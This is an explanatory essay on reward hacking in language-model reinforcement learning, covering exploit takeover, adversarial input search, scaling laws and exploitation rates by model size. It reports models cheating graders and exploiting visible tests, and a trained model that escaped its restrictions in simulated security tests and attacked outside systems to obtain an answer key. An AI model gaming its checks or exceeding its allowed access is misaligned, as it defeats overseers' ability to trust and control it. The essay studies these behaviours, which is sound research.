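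Starting frequency is also not enough to predict when an exploit will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were cheating. Sampling more attempts per problem or putting easy problems first could make a model reach that point sooner. Problem orders chosen using a simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. These findings are consistent with those of Lyu and colleagues, since they predicted which of several exploits would take over within a run, whereas Deng's team compared training methods.

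These experiments use small models and mostly planted exploits, but large models also learn to exploit flawed rewards. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat in training, and in simulated security tests it broke out of its restrictions and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never did this. The trained model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, so its misbehaviour was extreme only where it seemed likely to raise its score.

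An exploit can also outlast the training run that produced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation for why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures, models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of those replies to fine-tune new models. Fine-tuning with log loss can make a habit common even in a model that would rarely have sampled it, so a later round of reinforcement learning may start with exploits that it could not have found on its own.

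## Searching over inputs compared with training the weights

During reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit only the grader errors that its own samples happen to hit. A search that holds the grader fixed and looks directly for high-scoring inputs can find errors that sampling would never reveal. The best-known results of such searches are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them, and synthetic images that activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. Many of the synthetic images look like noise to people. The search that produces these inputs works very differently from training, although the results seem to show where hard optimization of a learned objective leads.

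### How input search works

Training adjusts the weights on fixed data, whereas input search adjusts a single input with the weights fixed. For an image, the search computes the slope of the chosen score with respect to each colour value, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. A 32 × 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, which can all change independently.

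Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started this search from random noise and stopped once a classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. With an ordinary classifier, the images still looked like noise. The team produced many such images for each class and estimated that those for a single class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images that this network classifies as cats with high confidence therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images. A network that matches pictures to captions did no better. Images that it matched to a nonsense caption varied in about as many directions as images that it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

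The same search gave less strange results on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. For the most robust networks, the number of directions fell to about 250, and a few of the images were recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Strong optimization of an input therefore produces noise only when the network scores noise highly, as ordinary classifiers very often do.

### Why small changes add up

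Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the success of these searches with a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose each value may change by at most ε. The most effective change raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the contributions have the same sign. With n values and an average weight size of m,

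rise in score = ε × m × n

If the values move up or down at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have size m, the typical change in the score is only ε × m × √n. The table uses m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest possible change in a pixel value in an ordinary digital image.

| Values in the image | Most effective change | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
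| 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

In the largest image, the most effective change can lift a class's score from −3 to 2.9, raising its probability from 5% to 95%. The chance that a random change of the same size would lift the score even to zero is below 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. The table uses equally large weights for all three image sizes. If the weights shrank just enough to keep the typical effect of a random change on the score constant, the effect of the most effective change would still grow with √n.

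*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, in general, a small change is enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. In the example, that length is 3.9, so the shortest change that brings a score of −3 to zero has a length of 3/3.9, or 0.77. An image of this size with random values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 224.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, although people could still read the digits. A nonlinear network tested on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Adding random noise of the same size to its training images only reduced the error to 86.2%, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Training a network on images altered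 by the search reduced the error to 17.9%.

Deep networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly how networks respond along straight lines through the input space. It found significant bends even within small changes to the input, with more bends in adversarial directions than in random ones. This refutes the assumption that a network is effectively linear around each input. A search that recomputes the slopes after every step doesn't need that assumption, so the sum of many small contributions may still roughly explain why it succeeds.

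### What is different about training the weights

Weights and inputs play the same role in a linear score, so this arithmetic gives no reason to think that weights are harder to optimize. The main difference is that changing one image affects only that image's score, while changing the weights can affect every image's score, and training optimizes the average. Suppose a change to the weights would gain 10 points on one image in 10,000 and lose 0.01 points on each of the others. The average would fall by about 0.009, so training would move away from that change. A search over that one image would accept a 10-point gain because no other image's score would be affected.

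Shared weights constrain a large network only weakly, though, since such a network can memorize a random label for every training image. But it memorizes those labels only because they are in the training data. Ordinary supervised training does not reward a network for misjudging altered images, so adversarial examples are errors that training left uncorrected, rather than solutions it selected. These errors matter if something later searches for them.

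Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model comes closer to a search over inputs, because the policy's replies are the reward model's inputs. But an input search can use the reward model's gradients to find higher-scoring text, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses only the scores of replies that the policy has sampled. Like the random noise in Goodfellow's experiment, those samples will seldom include the inputs that a directed search would find.

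### What a policy would pay to use the found text

Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the open reward model whose scores for ordinary replies had looked roughly normal. Over 1,000 rounds, the search changed the tokens of 133-token texts to raise their scores. The best text scored 2.24, while replies from the base policy, a 7-billion-weight chat model called Llama 2, averaged about −0.33. (The paper prints this average without the minus sign, but its figure for the gain in reward requires one.)

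The base policy gave the text a log-probability of about −1,340, or a chance of 1 in 10⁵⁸². That is 10.1 nats per token, compared with 10.4 for tokens picked uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000.

Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that gives this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy:

KL ≈ 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) = 13.35 nats

gain in average reward ≈ 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

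A gain of 0.026 is very small for 13.35 nats. If the scores of ordinary replies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure), keeping only the best reply in 630,000 would also use 13.35 nats but would raise the average by 4.9. Under the same assumption, shifting probability slightly towards the better ordinary replies would gain 0.026 for about 0.0003 nats. The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards applies only if scores become enormous faster than texts become improbable, and this search found no sign of that. However, Kwa and colleagues tried only one search method on this model, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might find higher scores.

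A KL penalty might not keep the text rare. With β below about 0.002, the text's extra reward would outweigh its low probability, and the optimal policy would produce the text more often than a typical reply with an average score. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, an ordinary reply that scored above about 1 would still be more likely than the text. The more important obstacle is that training would never sample the text, just as it would never sample the arbitrary 100-token string discussed earlier.

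### When training ends up where a search would

Long training can produce text just as strange if there is a gradual path to it. In a second experiment, Kwa's team trained a language model with a billion weights on a heavy-tailed reward. They made the reward heavy-tailed by adding an error term based on how often a reply used the word "the". The training software kept adjusting the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its replies were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion.

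Almost every English reply already contains "the", and each further use raises the reward, whatever the prompt. Repetition probably also becomes more likely as it goes on, since a language model that has just read a long run of one word tends to predict that word again. The token search also improved its text step by step, but its intermediate texts were presumably gibberish too. The policy would almost never write such texts, so reinforcement learning could not have followed the same path.

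The experiment shows that a policy can drift to an extreme output that an input search might have found directly. It provides little evidence about how often this happens with realistic rewards, because the team built this flaw into the reward. They note that capping the reward would have prevented the result.

### Whether an agent would search for its own evaluator's errors

In the edge instantiation argument, an agent ranks its own plans, which resembles an input search with the agent's evaluation as the fixed score. Alex Turner, who had argued that reward is not the optimization target, denies that capable agents have to work this way. He compares two children, one of whom wants plans that his mother would rate as hard work, and so has a reason to look for plans that fool her. The other child cares about working hard. He also judges his plans, but he considers only a few and isn't searching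 for the one that would get the highest rating.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner adds that an agent's values steer its search for plans, including which plans it thinks about next. An agent that cares about learning and can reflect on its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool its judgment, because being fooled would mean learning less. On this view, an agent's values don't have to withstand a search for their errors, because the agent doesn't want to run one.

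An agent that considers more plans is more likely to choose one that fools it. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the agent into giving it the top rating. If the agent considers three random plans per decision, it encounters such a plan in about three of every million decisions. If it ranks a million random plans per decision, it encounters at least one in about 63% of decisions, and then chooses one.

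But real agents don't draw their plans at random. If training has shaped an agent's planning habits to score well, the first three plans it thinks of may already be heavily selected. The agent's values could also be slightly wrong. If the designers sometimes mistook pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewarded the agent for them, it may have learned to value the pictures. It would then pursue them with all its ability, without having to fool itself.

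Turner seems right that an agent can plan without searching for its evaluator's mistakes, but training might still produce agents that do search for them. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments attacked outside systems to get an answer key, so at least one large model has learned to direct its planning at the score.

### Search by the trained system

A training process that explores narrowly can still produce a system that searches widely. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of using computation. Direct optimization works on each case as it comes up, like a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortized optimization does the computation in advance by training a network on many cases, so that the network can answer a new one quickly. Input search is direct, while a policy trained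 by gradient descent is amortized.

Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to have different risks. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour. An amortized optimizer should mostly stay near the solutions in its training data and fail mainly by generalizing badly. Many systems combine the two. In the Go program AlphaGo, for example, trained networks suggest promising moves and a search explores them. Millidge doubted that the networks of the time could run a powerful search within a single pass from input to output, but thought that one might form over many passes if a model could write text and read it back. Reasoning models now write and read back thousands of tokens at a time.

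A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much a trained system can find at run time. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length, and is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof.

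The counterexample is a map in three variables that sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that checking it is extremely quick, but that such a map looked "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". For the map to be reversible near every point, a certain polynomial computed from it must be constant. That polynomial could have a degree as high as 18, in which case 1,329 coefficients, all but the constant term, would have to be zero. The map's three polynomials have degree at most seven and only 360 coefficients between them. Even if each of these could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

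Fable evidently did not try maps at random. Tao's post works through a later explanation, in which the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial factors into such a pair in three ways, so three points can share one output. It is unclear how much of Fable's success came from trying possibilities and how much from mathematical knowledge already in its weights. Fable could not have learned the answer by imitation during training, because nobody had published a counterexample.

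Here the target was exact, so an unusual solution was what the mathematicians wanted. If the target had been a flawed grader's approval, the same ability might have found an answer that the grader wrongly accepted, even if nothing similar had appeared in a training rollout. Narrow exploration during training therefore limits which habits a policy acquires, but it gives much less assurance about what a capable policy will find when it searches on its own.

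## Whether larger models and more compute optimize harder

Developers keep training larger models and using more compute, so training may optimize harder in the future. A larger model might reach a better score on the same objective, need a smaller change to reach a given score, or exploit the objective's flaws more. Only greater exploitation leads directly towards extreme optima, because a model can also raise its score by solving more problems as intended.

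### How scores rise with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. They trained models on mathematics problems without a KL penalty and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. After the earliest stage, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

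R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. The ceiling A is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The model has made half its possible gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the rest of the run. The curve's formula implies that the model had made 93% of its possible gain halfway through and 98% by the end. The table gives the fitted values for several runs and the share of the possible gain that the formula implies after 16,000 GPU-hours.

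| Run | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain | Share of gain after 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 97% |
| Same model, longer replies allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 | 66% |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 90% |

The larger model has the highest ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute. But all of these ceilings are below the objective's maximum, a pass rate of 1. They also depend on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised one ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model and reward. So when the reward stops rising, the cause may be a fixable fault in the training method.

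Most runs stop too early to show where the score levels off, so several groups in 2026 used a simpler, log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived it as an approximation to the S-curve before it levels off. It cannot hold forever, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The early part of a run is also a poor guide to how much further the reward can rise. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then trained for another 150 steps. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

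Shen's team also studied what makes the reward rise faster, using chess as a small-scale version of language-model training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that have one best move at each step. With equal reinforcement learning compute, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster, and the amount of data affected their speed of improvement more than model size did. On hard puzzles, training lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also raised the probability of some wrong moves that the model already preferred, although these earned no reward.

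Under the fitted law, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. If this holds at larger scales, reinforcement learning compute will grow faster than total compute.

The returns to model size itself seem to diminish. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics problems. The failure rate fell in proportion to C⁻ᵏ, where C is compute and k depends on the number of weights N:

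k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max and N₀ are constants. Larger models have a higher k, so they learn more efficiently, but k approaches a limit, and the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion weights. With little compute, the 32-billion-weight model did better than the 72-billion-weight one because each of its steps used less compute.

### Training compute compared with thinking time

Developers can also use compute to let a model reason for longer while it answers, which is called inference scaling. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this with reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition benchmark, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the slope for training is about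 half as steep, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more training compute.

The figure is round. Taken literally, those readings imply a factor of about 4,300. Ord also cites a chart covering o1 and its successor o3, in which 10,000 times more training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. That implies a factor of about 7,400.

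Ord argues that developers could make such increases only because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference scaling is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but calls the data behind Ord's estimate thin, because the slopes come from a few points on charts that mostly lack compute figures. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, which used much less compute than o1 and o3, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same improvement, so an improvement that required 10,000 times as much compute would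 require only 100 times as much.

Ord's comparison is mainly relevant to where optimization happens. If inference scaling gives the better return, more of the optimization will happen while the model is in use, as a search for a good answer to each question. Slow gains on competition problems are also only weak evidence that exploits will grow slowly, because an exploit that works on every prompt can spread faster than real skill.

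### Whether larger models need smaller changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common improvements are near a pretrained model's weights. They define solution density as

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

where θ is the list of weights, s is the score on a task, and m is the required improvement. The noise ε changes each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. The improved networks tended to be specialists, which did better on one task and worse on others.

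The noise is equally large for each weight in every model, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights, from about 22 for the smallest model to 179 for the largest. A higher density therefore does not quite mean that larger models need to move less.

Gan and Isola then tried guessing as a replacement for reinforcement learning. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and took a vote among their answers to each test question. For models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO at equal training compute. The comparison gave guessing an advantage, because the PPO and GRPO models answered each question only once, and voting improved their scores too when it was applied to them.

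Keeping the best 50 of 5,000 copies is only 6.6 bits of selection, so the result would suggest that a pretrained model needs very little optimization pressure to improve on these tasks. Guessing achieved almost nothing with networks that had no pretraining. Some of the improvement was superficial. For a model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of its final accuracy came from correcting the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 came from problems it had previously got wrong.

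Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model its own fixed set of random numbers to add to its output scores, which consistently made some tokens more likely and others less likely. They then took a vote among the best copies, as Gan and Isola had done. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark.

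| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Random weight changes, selection and voting | 74.7% |
| Original model, repeated sampling and voting | 77.7% |
| Random changes to output scores, selection and voting | 81.3% |

Selection still mattered for weaker models because their unfiltered answers were too unreliable for a vote. Dufour's team also found that small weight changes act mostly by shifting the output scores. A linear approximation of those shifts reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token.

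The rebuttal concludes that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain the gains without a dense neighbourhood of expert networks. It does not rule out such a neighbourhood, and its language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights. It weakens the evidence from guessing more than it weakens the density measurements, which involve no voting. But a random change can also raise a single network's score by correcting its answer format, so a high density does not necessarily mean that networks with new skills are nearby.

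*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) limited the size of the update directly. Its method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's own weights and trains a few extra numbers, which adjust many weights at once through fixed matrices. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. With 120, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their peak performance.

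Here too, some of the gain may come from format. The paper lists an 88.2% score from earlier work for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, so the model could probably already solve many of the problems it failed at the 76% baseline. However, across six benchmarks of varying difficulty, training only 196 numbers still gave 87% of the improvement from training every weight.

The number of trained parameters measures how much information an update can hold, not how far the weights move or how much the behaviour changes. A single parameter can affect every reply. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about ten times what the six-digit service code needs, so a very small update could still hold a harmful exploit.

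If larger models need smaller changes, they also need less optimization pressure to reach a given score, because more of their replies already get that score before training.

### Exploitation rates by model size

Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable reinforcement learning agents in simulated settings, such as traffic control, often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Recent measurements on language models do not show a consistent increase in this effect with model size.

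*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies of three sizes trained against a weak AI grader, which gave credit for each criterion it judged a reply to have met. A panel of graders not used in training judged whether the credit was deserved. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria. That share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, so they had become more capable without exploiting the grader at a faster rate. Gao and colleagues also found nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores for their two policy sizes.

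Two other comparisons found less exploitation in stronger models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, the exploitation rate fell with model size. With the better of two reward designs, it was still 11.9% for a model with 32 billion weights. The poorer design remained misleading even at that size.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much coding agents exploit the tests they can see. More capable models exploited them less, but exploitation increased with the length of the program. The 90th percentile of exploitation across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although length explained only 21% of the variation. A stronger model may therefore exploit tests less on any given task but be given longer tasks, where exploitation is more common.

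Task difficulty complicates comparisons between weaker and stronger models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat built in. For most of the models and puzzles, the cheating rate rose with difficulty. The same puzzle is easier for a stronger model, so a stronger model may cheat less for that reason alone.

Harder problems can also reduce cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on harder programming problems, the cheating rates were all lower than on an easier benchmark, and the highest was 14%. They suggest this is because the cheats themselves were harder to carry out.

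Deng and colleagues found that the onset of cheating also shifts with model size and learning rate, so comparing models after a fixed number of steps could mean measuring one before it starts cheating and another after.

### Telling pressure from capability

A higher score after training may come from a better starting model, stronger selection during training, or both. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a smaller and a larger model train on the same problem, and the grader accepts both honest solutions and one kind of cheat.

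| Replies | Smaller, before | Smaller, after | Larger, before | Larger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, accepted | 9.9% | 80% | 59.9% | 90% |
| Cheating, accepted | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Rejected | 90% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The larger model ends with the higher score, so by that measure it is more capable, and it cheats half as often. It also needed much less selection, so training put less pressure on it. Raising its acceptance rate from 60% to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 nats, while raising the smaller model's from 10% to 90% requires at least 1.76 nats.

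Training favoured cheating more strongly in the larger model, even though that model cheats less often. It multiplied the odds of cheating, relative to solving the problem honestly, by 33 in the larger model and by 12 in the smaller one. The higher score did not require any change in these odds, because a filter that kept only accepted replies would have left them the same.

Greater pressure would therefore mean stronger selection relative to each model's own starting policy. For pressure towards a flaw, the odds of exploiting the flaw would have to grow by a larger factor during training. A better final score is not enough to show greater pressure, and neither is a new ability to cheat in ways that smaller models could not.

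The rubric experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. If the share of undeserved credit rose from 39% to 64%, the odds that a newly credited criterion was undeserved grew about 2.8-fold. The growth was similar at all three model sizes, so in this experiment more training increased exploitation but a larger model did not increase it further. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only three sizes and one weak grader, and the policies also differed in how well they could do the task honestly.

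A better test would start all models from the same honest pass rate. The puzzles in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* have adjustable difficulty, so researchers could give the larger model harder puzzles until its honest pass rate matched the smaller model's. They could then train both on the same flawed reward for the same number of steps and compare how much each model's odds of cheating grow.
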